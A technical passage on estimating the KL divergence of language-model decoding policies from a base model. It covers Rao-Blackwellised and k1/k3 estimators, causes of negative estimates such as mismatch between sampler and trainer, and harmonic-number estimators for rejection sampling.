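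In the film-review experiment, Amini and colleagues obtained a mean of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11 for M = 1, compared with 0.16 for k1. The standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.07 with M = 5, and 0.03 and 0.05 with M = 10. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. This reduction is useful, though much smaller than in the two-token example. The estimator needs only the next-token distributions, which a fixed prompt or a guided decoder also provides.

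### The variance guarantee

For a single token, the variance of this estimator is never higher than that of k1, because averaging out part of the randomness cannot increase the variance of a term. The variance of the sum over a response can be higher, although Amini and colleagues state that it never is. Their proof treats the steps of a response as independent, but the early tokens determine which prefixes come later.

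The Rao-Blackwellised estimator can have a higher variance than k1, even for two-token responses. Suppose the base model generates Yes with probability 0.8 and No otherwise, and follows Yes with a full stop with probability 0.25. The policy generates Yes and No equally often, always puts a full stop after Yes, and leaves the punctuation after No unchanged. Every response the policy can produce is 2.5 times as likely under the policy as under the base model, so k1 equals log 2.5, or 0.916 nats, on every draw. The Rao-Blackwellised estimator gives 1.609 for Yes and 0.223 for No. Its mean is also 0.916, but its standard deviation is 0.693, while that of k1 is zero.

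This policy has the same output distribution as a filter that rejects "Yes!" and accepts 40% of samples. Any decoder that reproduces a filter token by token has a constant log-ratio, so k1 gives the exact KL divergence from a single sample, while the Rao-Blackwellised estimator usually does not.

In general, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator can have higher variance than the plain Monte Carlo estimator when tokens with a high log-ratio lead to prefixes where little divergence remains. This could happen with guided decoders. For example, a decoder that steers towards positive reviews may barely change the later token probabilities once a reply has opened with praise.

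An engineer who has computed both estimates can combine them. Their difference has mean zero, so it can serve as a control variate:

Rao-Blackwellised + a × (k1 − Rao-Blackwellised)

Setting a to 0 gives the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, and setting it to 1 gives k1. The best coefficient does at least as well as either. In the first two-token example, the best coefficient is 0.21 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.147 to 0.069. In the counterexample, the best coefficient is 1. The difference between the two estimators contains log-ratios but no likelihood ratios, so rare responses distort it far less than they distort k3. As with k3, fitting the coefficient on separate draws keeps the estimate unbiased.

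### Cost, and shortening the vocabulary sum

The extra computing time is small. Amini and colleagues point out that the network already computes a score for every token in the vocabulary to sample the next one. Summing over the vocabulary once more takes time proportional to its size, so the overall order of the running time doesn't change.

Memory can be a bigger problem. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give typical vocabulary sizes of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens and note that exact KL requires the full set of scores from both models at every position. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, storing these scores in single precision takes about 1.2 gigabytes. Training needs them to compute gradients, but someone who only wants to measure the divergence can process one position at a time and keep a running total, which takes about 1.2 megabytes.

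Guided decoders must also compute the values. The prefix scorer in controlled decoding gives values for the whole vocabulary, but ARGS runs a reward model on every candidate token. In the tests in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ARGS took about 30 seconds per response with 10 candidates and 55 seconds with 20. Scoring 150,000 candidates per step would be far too slow, but ARGS can only return tokens from its shortlist, so the sum for D needs only those tokens.

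For policies that use the whole vocabulary, Zhang and Ba propose summing exactly over the k most likely tokens and estimating the rest from one token drawn from outside the top k. They multiply that token's log-ratio by the total probability outside the top k. This estimate is unbiased for every k. Drawing this token separately gives lower variance than reusing the token in the response, which rarely falls outside the top k.

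Dropping the remaining tokens biases the result, and the bias can be large even when they hold little probability. Suppose the tokens outside the top k hold 2% of the probability under the base model and 1% under the policy, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. D is 0.0031 nats, but the sum over the top k is 0.0101. Over 300 tokens, the true total is 0.94 nats and the truncated total is 3.02. If the policy instead makes those tokens more likely, the truncated sum can be negative.

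Zhang and Ba found that dropping the remaining tokens hardly affected training when k = 32. A model that learned to answer questions using a search engine scored 42.2% on average without them and 42.3% with them. This does not show that the truncated sum is an accurate estimate, because the scores measure how well the model answered questions, and the penalty used the KL divergence from a reference model to the policy, the opposite direction to the one here.

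A better shortcut is to treat all tokens outside the top k as a single token. Its probability is 1 minus the sum of the top-k probabilities, so this takes almost no extra computation. By the data-processing inequality, the result is never negative and never exceeds D. In the example it gives the exact value, 0.0031, because the policy did not change the relative probabilities of the tokens outside the top k. If it had, the result would be less than D.

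### Truncation, rollouts and lookahead

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It meets the condition if the engineer applies the same cut when scoring a response and divides each kept token's probability by the total for the kept tokens. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and p is 0.9. The decoder keeps the first three, which total 0.95, so D is −log 0.95, or 0.051 nats. Dividing by p instead would give 0.105 nats. If the decoder also uses guidance, the scoring program must apply guidance and truncation in the same order as the decoder. Rounding differences can still move a token across the cut, causing the scoring program to give zero probability to a token the decoder produced.

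Random rollouts violate the condition. A rollout is a completion sampled from the base model to estimate the value of a candidate token. Suppose two candidates each have a base probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the decoder uses one rollout for each. Rollouts from the first candidate receive a reward of 4 or 0 equally often, and rollouts from the second always receive 0. The decoder then picks the first candidate with probability 0.982 or 0.5, depending on the rollout, which averages to 0.741. Inserting the average reward of 2 into the formula incorrectly gives 0.881. Averaging the log-ratios computed from the actual rollouts also gives the wrong result, a divergence of 0.30 nats when the true value is 0.12.

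The operator can restore the condition by deriving the random seed from the prefix, so that the same prefix always produces the same rollouts. The values are then fixed for each prefix, so the decoder has an exact likelihood even though the values still contain estimation error. If the decoder saves the values while sampling, scoring the response does not require repeating the rollouts. The measured divergence applies to that particular choice of seeds and can differ from that of a decoder that draws fresh rollouts every time.

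A decoder can look ahead several tokens and still have an exact likelihood if its search is deterministic. For example, it might extend each candidate token greedily by five tokens, score the results and sample one candidate from the renormalised distribution. Each token's probability is then a computable function of the prefix, although computing it takes a lot of compute. The decoder could also sample whole blocks of tokens from a normalised distribution, but with a vocabulary of 100,000, normalising over blocks of just two tokens already requires a sum of ten billion terms. Drawing a few random blocks and keeping the best avoids this sum, but the likelihood of the output can't then be computed directly.

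### Several tokenisations of one text

Different token sequences can spell the same text. A model might write "unhappy" as one token or as "un" followed by "happy". The probability of the text is the sum over all the sequences that spell it, but a long text has too many of these sequences to add up.

Suppose the base model produces "unhappy" as one token with probability 0.09 and as two tokens with probability 0.01, while the policy uses each tokenization with probability 0.05. Both produce the word with probability 0.10, so it contributes nothing to the divergence between texts, but it contributes 0.051 nats to the divergence between token sequences. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between token sequences is an upper bound on the divergence between texts.

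The exact likelihood and the Rao-Blackwellised estimator are both computed from token sequences, so the engineer has to save the tokens that the decoder produced. Converting the displayed text back into tokens may give a different sequence, and the log-ratio would then be for a response that the policy did not draw. Tokenising the prompt and response together can cause the same problem, because it may merge the last characters of the prompt with the first characters of the response.

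## Why an estimate can be negative

The KL divergence is never negative, but k1 can be. When there are few responses, a negative average is often due to sampling noise, and drawing more will usually make it positive. If the average stays negative however many responses the engineer draws, the program has scored the responses with a distribution that did not produce them.

### Sampling noise

When the policy is close to the base model, the log-ratio is about −δ + δ²/2, with δ = r − 1. Its variance is roughly the average of δ², and its mean, the divergence, is half of that. Therefore

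Var[log-ratio] ≈ 2 KL(π||π0)

In the running example with four equally likely answers, the variance is 0.271 and twice the divergence is 0.244.

The average over M responses has a standard deviation of about √(2KL/M). If the divergence falls by a factor of 100, the standard deviation falls only by a factor of 10, so small divergences are the hardest to measure. If we treat the average as normally distributed, its chance of being negative is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −√(M × KL/2). For a divergence of 0.05 nats, this is 31% with 10 responses, 6% with 100 and less than one in a million with 1,000. Keeping the probability below 5% takes about 5.4/KL responses, which is 108 for a divergence of 0.05 nats and 5,400 for 0.001.

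A negative average from a small sample is a valid result if it is reported with an interval. For example, if ten log-ratios have a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.32, the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.20. Since the true divergence cannot be negative, the data are compatible with a divergence between 0 and 0.20 nats. When an estimate averages several responses to each of many prompts, the interval should be based on the spread between the prompt averages, because all log-ratios for a prompt have the same expected value, which is that prompt's divergence.

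Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many responses. If the next-token distributions are available, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator often needs fewer responses for the same width, and it is never negative.

### Clipping

Replacing negative values with zero also removes the minus sign, but it biases the estimate upward. How much depends on whether the engineer clips each log-ratio or only their average. For log-ratios that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.1, the estimates have these means:

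| | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Average clipped at zero | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| Each log-ratio clipped at zero | 0.153 | 0.153 |

Clipping each negative log-ratio to zero biases the estimate upward, because the negative log-ratios in the divergence formula have to offset the positive ones. Sampling more responses does not remove this bias. In the running example, clipping gives 0.285 nats instead of 0.122.

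Clipping the average does little harm if the engineer does it once, at the end. Clipping each prompt's average before averaging over prompts does more harm. With 500 prompts and 10 responses to each, the result would still be around 0.070, even though it uses 5,000 responses.

### Scoring with the wrong distribution

Suppose the policy π produces the responses, but the program computes their likelihood under another distribution, s. The average log-ratio then converges to the mean of log s(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over responses drawn from π. Adding and subtracting log π(y|x) gives

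Σ_y π(y|x) log [s(y|x)/π0(y|x)] = KL(π||π0) − KL(π||s)

Since KL(π||s) is never negative, scoring with the wrong distribution always lowers the mean. The mean is negative whenever KL(π||s) is larger than KL(π||π0), regardless of the number of responses.

For example, a base model gives two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and an instruction changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Greedy decoding then always returns the first answer, so the policy's divergence from the base model is log(1/0.7), or 0.357 nats. If the program scores the answer with the prompted model's probability of 0.6, every response has a log-ratio of log(0.6/0.7), or −0.154. This agrees with the formula, because KL(π||s) is log(1/0.6), or 0.511 nats, and 0.357 − 0.511 = −0.154.

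A confidence interval does not reveal the mistake here. Every response has the same log-ratio, so the interval has zero width and contains only the wrong value. The value −0.154 is also not an estimate for the prompted model with ordinary sampling, whose divergence is 0.023 nats.

The same mistake is easy to make with best-of-n, by storing the log-probability that the sampling program returns for the highest-reward response. This is the base model's log-probability, so s equals π0 and every log-ratio is zero. In the running example, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.157 nats, but the estimate is 0, as it would be for any n.

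A positive estimate can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the operator adds an instruction, draws 16 responses from the prompted model and returns the best one. Scoring these returned responses with the prompted model makes the mean too low by KL(π||s), which is at most log 16, or 2.77 nats. If the true divergence is 8 nats, the estimate converges to a plausible value of at least 5.2 nats.

### A test on the sum of the log-ratios

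With the correct scorer, a very negative total is unlikely. The mean of r under π is then at most 1, as the section on k3 showed, and for independent responses the mean of the product of their r values is also at most 1. The product equals exp(−sum of log-ratios). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches c with probability at most 1/c, so

P(sum of log-ratios ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−t)

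A sum of −3 or less therefore has a probability of at most 5%, and a sum of −7 or less at most 0.1%. In the greedy example, the sum passes −3 after 20 responses and −7 after 46. The bound does not assume a normal distribution, and it holds for responses of any length and for different prompts. However, the test can detect a wrong scorer only if the sum is negative.

### Why k3 hides the mistake

Switching to the k3 estimator, which is never negative, is a good response to a negative estimate if the cause is noise and the policy is close to the base model without excluding any responses. If the scorer is wrong, k3 removes the negative values that could reveal the error but does not correct it.

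In the greedy example, r is 0.7/0.6 on every draw, so k3 is always 0.0125 nats. This matches neither the policy's true divergence, which is 0.357 nats, nor the divergence in the other direction, which is infinite. It also differs from the divergences for the prompted model with ordinary sampling, which are 0.0226 and 0.0216 nats in the two directions.

The documentation of *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library TorchRL, warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user passes in as the sampling distribution. For tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither KL divergence. The function receives only log-probabilities, so it cannot check where the tokens came from.

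### Temperature, truncation and minimum length

Mismatched decoding settings commonly cause wrong scores. If the decoder samples at temperature 0.7 and the program scores at temperature 1, s is not the distribution that drew the tokens. Ignoring truncation can cause large errors in long responses. For the earlier decoder that discards 5% of the probability at each of 300 steps, scoring with the untruncated model makes the estimate 15.4 nats too low.

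Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older guide to its training library TRL, warns that estimates can be negative with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, or with a minimum length, which blocks the end symbol until the response is long enough. A minimum length makes the log-ratios negative when the model gives the end symbol a high probability. The guide instead attributes the problem to a very low probability, but that would raise the probabilities of the other tokens and make the log-ratios positive.

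Suppose the base model gives the end symbol a probability of 0.01 at each of the first 20 steps, the tuned model gives it 0.9, and the relative probabilities of the other tokens are the same in both models. The decoder blocks the end symbol, so each sampled token has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.99), or −2.29. The 20 tokens add −45.9 nats to the estimate, but the true divergence over them is 0.2 nats. When training subtracts the KL estimate from the reward as a penalty, a negative estimate can raise the reward. Hugging Face therefore recommends turning off top-k, top-p and the minimum length.

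Turning off top-p works in training, where the engineer can choose how to sample. But if the deployed policy uses top-p, turning it off means measuring a different policy. The scoring program should apply the same temperature, truncation and blocked tokens as the decoder, or use the log-probabilities that the sampler recorded, provided they reflect these settings. The slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* note that version 1 of the engine in vLLM, a widely used program for generating text, could not at first return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from. This has since been fixed.

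### Differences between sampling and scoring software

Even with identical settings, two programs can give the same token different probabilities if they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Engineers often generate text with a fast program such as vLLM but compute likelihoods with their training software. The policy π is then the distribution in the sampling program, and s is the one in the scoring program.

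Researchers have studied this gap since 2025 because it can destabilise reinforcement learning. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports measurements on small Qwen3 models. The gap was about 0.02 nats per token when the sampler used FP8, an 8-bit number format, and below 0.001 when it used the 16-bit format BF16. With FP8 it totalled 8.9 nats on long responses, in an experiment that capped responses at 377 tokens. If this total is the average of log π − log s, it is the term KL(π||s). A policy 5 nats from the base model would then have an estimate of 5 − 8.9 = −3.9 nats.

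The gap also matters for BF16 if responses are long. An error of 0.001 nats per token would add up to 10 nats over a 10,000-token response from a reasoning model.

Individual tokens can differ greatly in log-probability even when the average difference is small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM with the training program FSDP on the same weights and found a small average difference, but one close to 1 nat for the worst tokens. In one solution to a maths problem, vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", while FSDP's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. If FSDP's probability were exactly 0 rather than rounded to 0, a single such token would make the estimate minus infinity.

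How much the two programs differ also depends on the type of model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found only small differences for a model that uses all its weights for every token, but occasional very large ones for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can make the two programs choose different subnetworks, which affects all later layers.

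Yu and colleagues also found that the typical difference in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], hardly depends on how confident the model is. But the same difference changes a token's log-probability more when the token is less likely. A shift of 0.1 in the log-odds changes the log-probability by about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.99, and by about 0.05 for one with probability 0.5. We should therefore expect larger errors on open-ended text than on text where the next token is nearly certain.

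### Finding and removing the software gap

The mismatch does not show up if both likelihoods come from the scoring program. If an engineer tests the set-up on the unmodified base model, where the divergence should be zero, the scoring program will subtract a number from itself and return zero however large the mismatch is. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, k1 and k3 between successive versions of a model stayed close to those of a run without mismatch for the first 700 training steps, although the reward was already falling.

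To detect the gap, the engineer has to compare the sampler's recorded log-probabilities with the scoring program's values for the same tokens. Swift's *training inference mismatch* documentation lists ready-made measures, including the average and extreme differences. The extremes are worth checking because positive and negative differences can cancel in the average.

Taking log π from the sampler and log π0 from the scoring program removes the KL(π||s) term, but the two likelihoods still come from different programs. If the programs differ by 0.02 nats per token, the unmodified base model would appear to be 6 nats away from itself on a 300-token response. Computing both likelihoods with the sampling program is better, if it can score a given text. The test with the unmodified base model then measures the remaining error.

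Higher precision also helps. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the mismatch to rounding in BF16. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16, another 16-bit format. They drew 32 responses to each question in a set of competition maths questions, using temperature 1 and no top-p so that the two programs were comparable, and found a clearly smaller mismatch with FP16. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers, which complicates training but matters less for only scoring text.

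The mismatch disappears if the sampler and trainer perform exactly the same arithmetic, but this is slow. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, reports a KL divergence of around 0.001 between sampler and trainer with ordinary software and exactly 0 with matched software. Making the sampler's arithmetic independent of how many requests it processes at once increased the time for 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved attention routine. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that an exactly matched training run was 2.4 times slower.

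Matching also matters for greedy decoding. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should always give the same response, and got 80 different ones. The most common appeared 78 times. The 80 responses cannot all have probability 1, so giving each of them that probability makes the estimate too high by the entropy of the policy, −Σ π log π. For the 80 responses observed, this is at most log 80, or 4.4 nats. With the deterministic software, all 1,000 responses were identical.

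## Rejection sampling

The errors in the previous section arise when a program computes two likelihoods and subtracts one from the other. For the simplest form of rejection sampling, the engineer needs neither likelihood. The operator draws responses from the base model until one passes a fixed test, such as a safety classifier or a minimum reward, and returns that response. Such a test is a hard filter. The policy returns y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k is y, which has probability (1 − w)^(k−1) π0(y|x), where w is the acceptance rate. Adding up over k gives

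π(y|x) = π0(y|x) × [1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + …] = π0(y|x)/w

for every response that passes, and zero for the rest. The log-ratio is therefore log(1/w) for every response the policy can return, and

KL(π||π0) = log(1/w)

The filter needs 1/w draws on average, and the divergence is the logarithm of that number. For the earlier filter that accepts only C and D, w is 0.3, which again gives 1.204 nats.

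In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) sampled 30-token texts from the small model Gemma-2B and accepted only those containing the string "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, so the filtered policy's KL divergence from the base model is 6.07 nats.

### Other ways to satisfy the same filter

Many policies return only responses that pass. If p is any of them, its log-ratio against π0 is its log-ratio against the filtered policy π plus log(1/w), so

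KL(p||π0) = KL(p||π) + log(1/w)

The filtered policy is therefore the closest to the base model of all policies that always satisfy the filter, as Kim and colleagues point out. One of their examples is a filter that rejects any text containing the token "bad". A decoder could instead set that token's probability to zero at every step, which needs no retries but gives a different distribution. Suppose the base model starts with Yes or No equally often, then writes "bad" with probability 0.9 after Yes and never after No. The acceptance rate is 0.55, so the filtered policy's divergence from the base model is 0.598 nats. Only one in eleven of its responses starts with Yes, because the filter rejects 90% of those. The decoder still starts with Yes half the time, and its divergence is 1.151 nats.

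Operators can also save retries by filtering the output of a different model q, for example the base model with an instruction to satisfy the filter. The acceptance rate then gives the distance from q. Kim and colleagues trained a model to imitate the filtered policy, and 41.6% of its texts passed the "amazing" filter. Putting 0.416 into the formula gives 0.88 nats, but every returned text still contains the word, so the distance from the original Gemma model is at least 6.07 nats. For a filter on q with acceptance rate w_q, the log-ratio against the base model is

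log q(y|x) − log π0(y|x) + log(1/w_q)

and the engineer needs both likelihoods again.

### Plugging in an observed acceptance rate

The obvious way to estimate log(1/w) is to draw N responses from the base model, count the m that pass and compute −log(m/N). This estimate is biased upward because −log is convex, so underestimating the pass rate raises the estimate by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If nothing passes, the estimate is infinite. This happens 2.8% of the time with w = 0.3 and ten draws, and 37% with the "amazing" filter and 435 draws. Any filter that rejects some responses has a nonzero chance of rejecting all N, so the mean of the estimate is infinite for every N.

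Excluding runs in which no draw passes the filter makes the mean estimate finite but leaves it biased. With an acceptance probability of w = 0.3 and ten draws, the mean is 1.289 nats, while the true divergence is 1.204. When the filter accepts very few draws, the mean is instead too low, because no finite estimate from N draws can exceed log N.

Researchers who model human behaviour have the same problem when their model can simulate a person's answer but can't give its probability. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, consider adding one to both counts, which keeps the estimate finite. In the example with ten draws, −log[(m + 1)/(N + 1)] has a mean of 1.087 nats, which is too low. They explain that no formula based on a fixed number of draws can be unbiased for every w, because its mean is a polynomial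 in w of degree at most N, and log w is not a polynomial.

The bias is negligible with enough draws. When many responses pass, it is about (1 − w)/(2Nw), or about 0.001 nats for w = 0.3 and N = 1,000 draws.

### The harmonic estimator

A filter that redraws until something passes does not use a fixed number of draws, and this makes an unbiased estimate possible. From here on, M is the number of draws until acceptance. Beirami and colleagues estimate the divergence by the harmonic number

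H(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

with H(0) = 0. If the first draw passes, the estimate is 0, and if the fourth is the first to pass, it is 1.833. Van Opheusden and colleagues had already used the same estimator, with the opposite sign, and trace it to a statistics paper of 1959.

The proof uses the series

−log w = (1 − w) + (1 − w)²/2 + (1 − w)³/3 + …

H(M−1) includes the term 1/k exactly when M is greater than k, meaning the first k draws all failed. The probability of this is (1 − w)^k. The mean of H(M−1) is therefore the sum of (1 − w)^k/k over all k ≥ 1, which is the series for −log w.

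For w = 0.3, the estimator takes these values:

| Draws until acceptance | Probability | H(M−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 1.833 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 2.083 |
| 6 or more | 0.168 | 2.587 on average |

Weighted by their probabilities, they average 1.204.

The simpler estimator log M, which treats 1/M as the observed acceptance rate, is biased downward. Its mean here is 0.915 nats. For severe filters the bias is about 0.58 nats, and averaging over more runs does not reduce it. Only one function of M is unbiased for every w, because a function's power series is unique.

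### Variance

To find the variance, we need the mean of H(M−1)². The square is a double sum of 1/(jk) over all j and k below M, so its mean is the sum of (1 − w)^max(j,k)/(jk) over all j, k ≥ 1. The pairs with j = k contribute Σ (1 − w)^k/k², and the remaining pairs contribute 2 Σ (1 − w)^k H(k−1)/k.

From this we subtract the squared mean, (log w)², which is the double sum of (1 − w)^(j+k)/(jk). We can group its terms by s = j + k. Because

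1/(j(s − j)) = [1/j + 1/(s − j)]/s

the terms for a given s add up to 2(1 − w)^s H(s−1)/s. Summed over s, they equal the contribution of the pairs with j ≠ k and cancel it. What remains is

Var[H(M−1)] = Σ_k (1 − w)^k/k² = Li2(1 − w)

where Li2 is a standard function called the dilogarithm. It increases as w falls, but never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6 or about 1.645 (π here is the number, not the policy). The standard deviation is therefore at most 1.283 nats, however severe the filter.

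For w = 0.3, the variance is 0.889 and the standard deviation 0.943. The last two columns below show how many accepted responses to one prompt an engineer must average to bring the standard deviation down to a tenth of the divergence, and how many draws that takes:

| w | Divergence | SD of H(M−1) | Accepted responses | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
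| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.943 | 62 | 207 |
| 0.0023 | 6.07 | 1.28 | 5 | 2,200 |

The KL divergence is hardest to estimate with low relative error when the filter is mild. When the filter is severe, a few accepted responses are enough, though each takes many draws. If the filter is already in use, no extra draws are needed, since the operator only has to record how many each response took.

Van Opheusden and colleagues show that the standard deviation is within 30% of √(1 − w), the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators with the same average number of draws. The plug-in estimate is slightly more precise for the same number of draws when that number is large enough to make its bias negligible.

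### Several responses and several prompts

Suppose four responses to the same prompt took 1, 3, 2 and 8 draws. The harmonic estimates are 0, 1.5, 1 and 2.593, which average 1.273 nats. The same counts also give a standard error. By the argument used for the mean, the sum 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/(M−1)² has mean Li2(1 − w), and van Opheusden and colleagues use it as the variance estimate for a single run. These sums total 3.76 over the four responses, so the standard error of the average is √3.76/4 = 0.48 nats.

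It is more precise to combine the counts first. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives an unbiased estimator for r acceptances in N draws, where r is at least 2:

H(N−1) − H(r−1)

With 4 acceptances in 14 draws, the estimate is 3.180 − 1.833 = 1.347 nats. For large r, the estimator's variance is close to (1 − w)/r, while the average of r separate estimates has variance Li2(1 − w)/r. Combining the counts therefore reduces the variance by almost 40% when the filter accepts few draws.

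Combining counts across prompts biases the estimate, because each prompt has its own acceptance rate. Suppose a filter accepts every response on half the prompts and 1% of responses on the other half. The average divergence is half of log 100, or 2.30 nats. Drawing equally often for each prompt gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.505, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.68. Collecting one accepted response per prompt instead takes an average of 50.5 draws per acceptance, and the logarithm of that is 3.92. The harmonic estimator, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, is unbiased for the average divergence even with one accepted response per prompt.

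### Random acceptance

Some samplers accept a response y with a probability a(y) between 0 and 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, for example, use a form of rejection sampling to limit the damage when a reward model overrates poor responses. Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, train a network to set the acceptance probabilities for a generative model of images. In the notation used here, the resulting policy is

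π(y|x) = π0(y|x) a(y)/Z

where Z is the average of a(y) over base-model responses. Z is the probability that a draw is accepted, like w for a hard filter. The log-ratio is

log a(y) − log Z

and it now varies between responses. Since log a(y) is never positive, the divergence is at most log(1/Z).

The bound log(1/Z) can be far above the divergence. A sampler that accepts every response with probability one half leaves the distribution unchanged, so the divergence is zero, but log(1/Z) is 0.693 nats. In the running example, let the acceptance probabilities of A, B, C and D be 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1. Z is then 0.55 and log(1/Z) is 0.598, while the divergence is only 0.157. Halving all four probabilities doubles the average number of draws and raises log(1/Z) to 1.291, but the divergence is still 0.157. Bauer and Mnih note that, for this reason, samplers with very different acceptance rates can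 have the same output distribution.

An unbiased estimate needs the acceptance probability of the returned response as well as the count:

log a(y) + H(M−1)

The count is independent of the accepted response, so the variance of the estimate is Var[log a(y)] + Li2(1 − Z). A single estimate can be negative.

Sometimes a(y) is unknown, for instance when a language model judges each response and its verdicts vary from run to run. The engineer can rerun the judge on the returned response until it accepts again, counting M′ new runs. For a given y, the mean of −H(M′−1) is log a(y), so H(M−1) − H(M′−1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence. A response y needs 1/a(y) new runs on average, and the mean of 1/a(y) over returned responses is at most 1/Z.

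Bauer and Mnih instead estimate Z by averaging a(y) over base-model samples. They used ten billion samples for their final evaluation, which took only minutes because each sample was a short vector of random numbers. Generating that many language model responses would be infeasible. The logarithm of this average is also a biased estimate of log Z, as with the plug-in estimate for a hard filter.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

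Classical rejection sampling draws samples from a target distribution p that is known up to a normalizing constant C, with p(y) = P(y)/C. It draws each candidate y from a proposal distribution q and accepts it with probability P(y)/(c q(y)). The accepted samples follow p exactly if c is at least P(y)/q(y) for every response y. For language models, such a c is hard to find and may not exist.

*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) introduced quasi-rejection sampling, which works with any positive c. It accepts y with probability min(1, P(y)/(c q(y))), so its output distribution is proportional to min(P(y), c q(y)). A larger c brings this distribution closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate.

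Eikema and colleagues estimate how far the output is from the target. The quantity is KL(p||π), an average over responses from p, but they only have samples from q. They therefore use importance sampling, weighting each sample by p(y)/q(y):

KL(p||π) = log(C_c/C) + average over y from q of [p(y)/q(y)] log [P(y)/min(P(y), c q(y))]

Here C_c is the sum of min(P(y), c q(y)) over all responses. Averaging P(y)/q(y) and min(P(y), c q(y))/q(y) over the same samples gives estimates of C and C_c, respectively. If q rarely produces responses that are likely under the target, a limited sample can miss them and make the output distribution look closer to the target than it is.

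This divergence measures the sampler's error, while KL(π||π0) measures its distance from the base model. In the running example, let the base model be the proposal and let the target give all four answers equal probability:

| c | Acceptance rate | KL(p‖π), error | KL(π‖π0), distance from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.122 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.122 |

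With c = 0.625, the sampler accepts every sample, so its output distribution is the base model's and its divergence from the base model is zero. With c = 2.5, it samples exactly from the target, so its divergence from the base model is the target's, which is greater than zero.

When q is the base model, quasi-rejection sampling is a case of random acceptance, and log a(y) + H(M−1) estimates the distance from the base model. For any other proposal, the engineer has to add log q(y|x) − log π0(y|x) to this estimate.

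### Capped retries

So far the sampler could redraw without limit. Suppose the operator allows at most K draws from the base model and returns the last one if they all fail the filter. A response that passes then has probability

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) × [1 − (1 − w)^K]/w

and a response that fails has probability π0(y|x) × (1 − w)^(K−1). Within each group, the relative probabilities are those of the base model. The divergence is therefore the same as if we recorded only whether the response passed. With s = 1 − (1 − w)^K, the probability that the returned response passes,

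KL(π||π0) = s log(s/w) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s)/(1 − w)]

For w = 0.3 and K = 4, s is 0.760 and the divergence is 0.449 nats, compared with 1.204 for unlimited retries. The divergence rises to 0.935 with a cap of 8 and 1.179 with a cap of 16.

The harmonic estimator does not account for the cap. If the engineer counts four draws whenever the sampler reaches the cap, the estimator's mean is the sum of the first three terms of the series, or 1.059 nats. It is better to estimate w from all recorded draws for the prompt and use the formula above.

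Bauer and Mnih derive the version with random acceptance. If the sampler always accepts draw K, its output is a mixture of the uncapped policy and the base model, and the log-ratio is

log[(1 − α) a(y)/Z + α], with α = (1 − Z)^(K−1)

They capped the number of draws at 100. For an average acceptance probability of 0.015, one of the values they report, the unmodified distribution makes up 22% of the mixture.

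### A bound that does not need Z

This formula requires Z. Lawson, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Inspired Models*, avoid it by bounding the likelihood of the capped sampler from below. The likelihood of y is a sum over everything that could have happened on the way to it, including the position i at which the sampler returned it and the draws it rejected before. They choose a distribution g over positions and draw new samples y_t from the base model to stand in for the rejected ones. After subtracting log π0(y|x), their bound on the log-ratio is the average of

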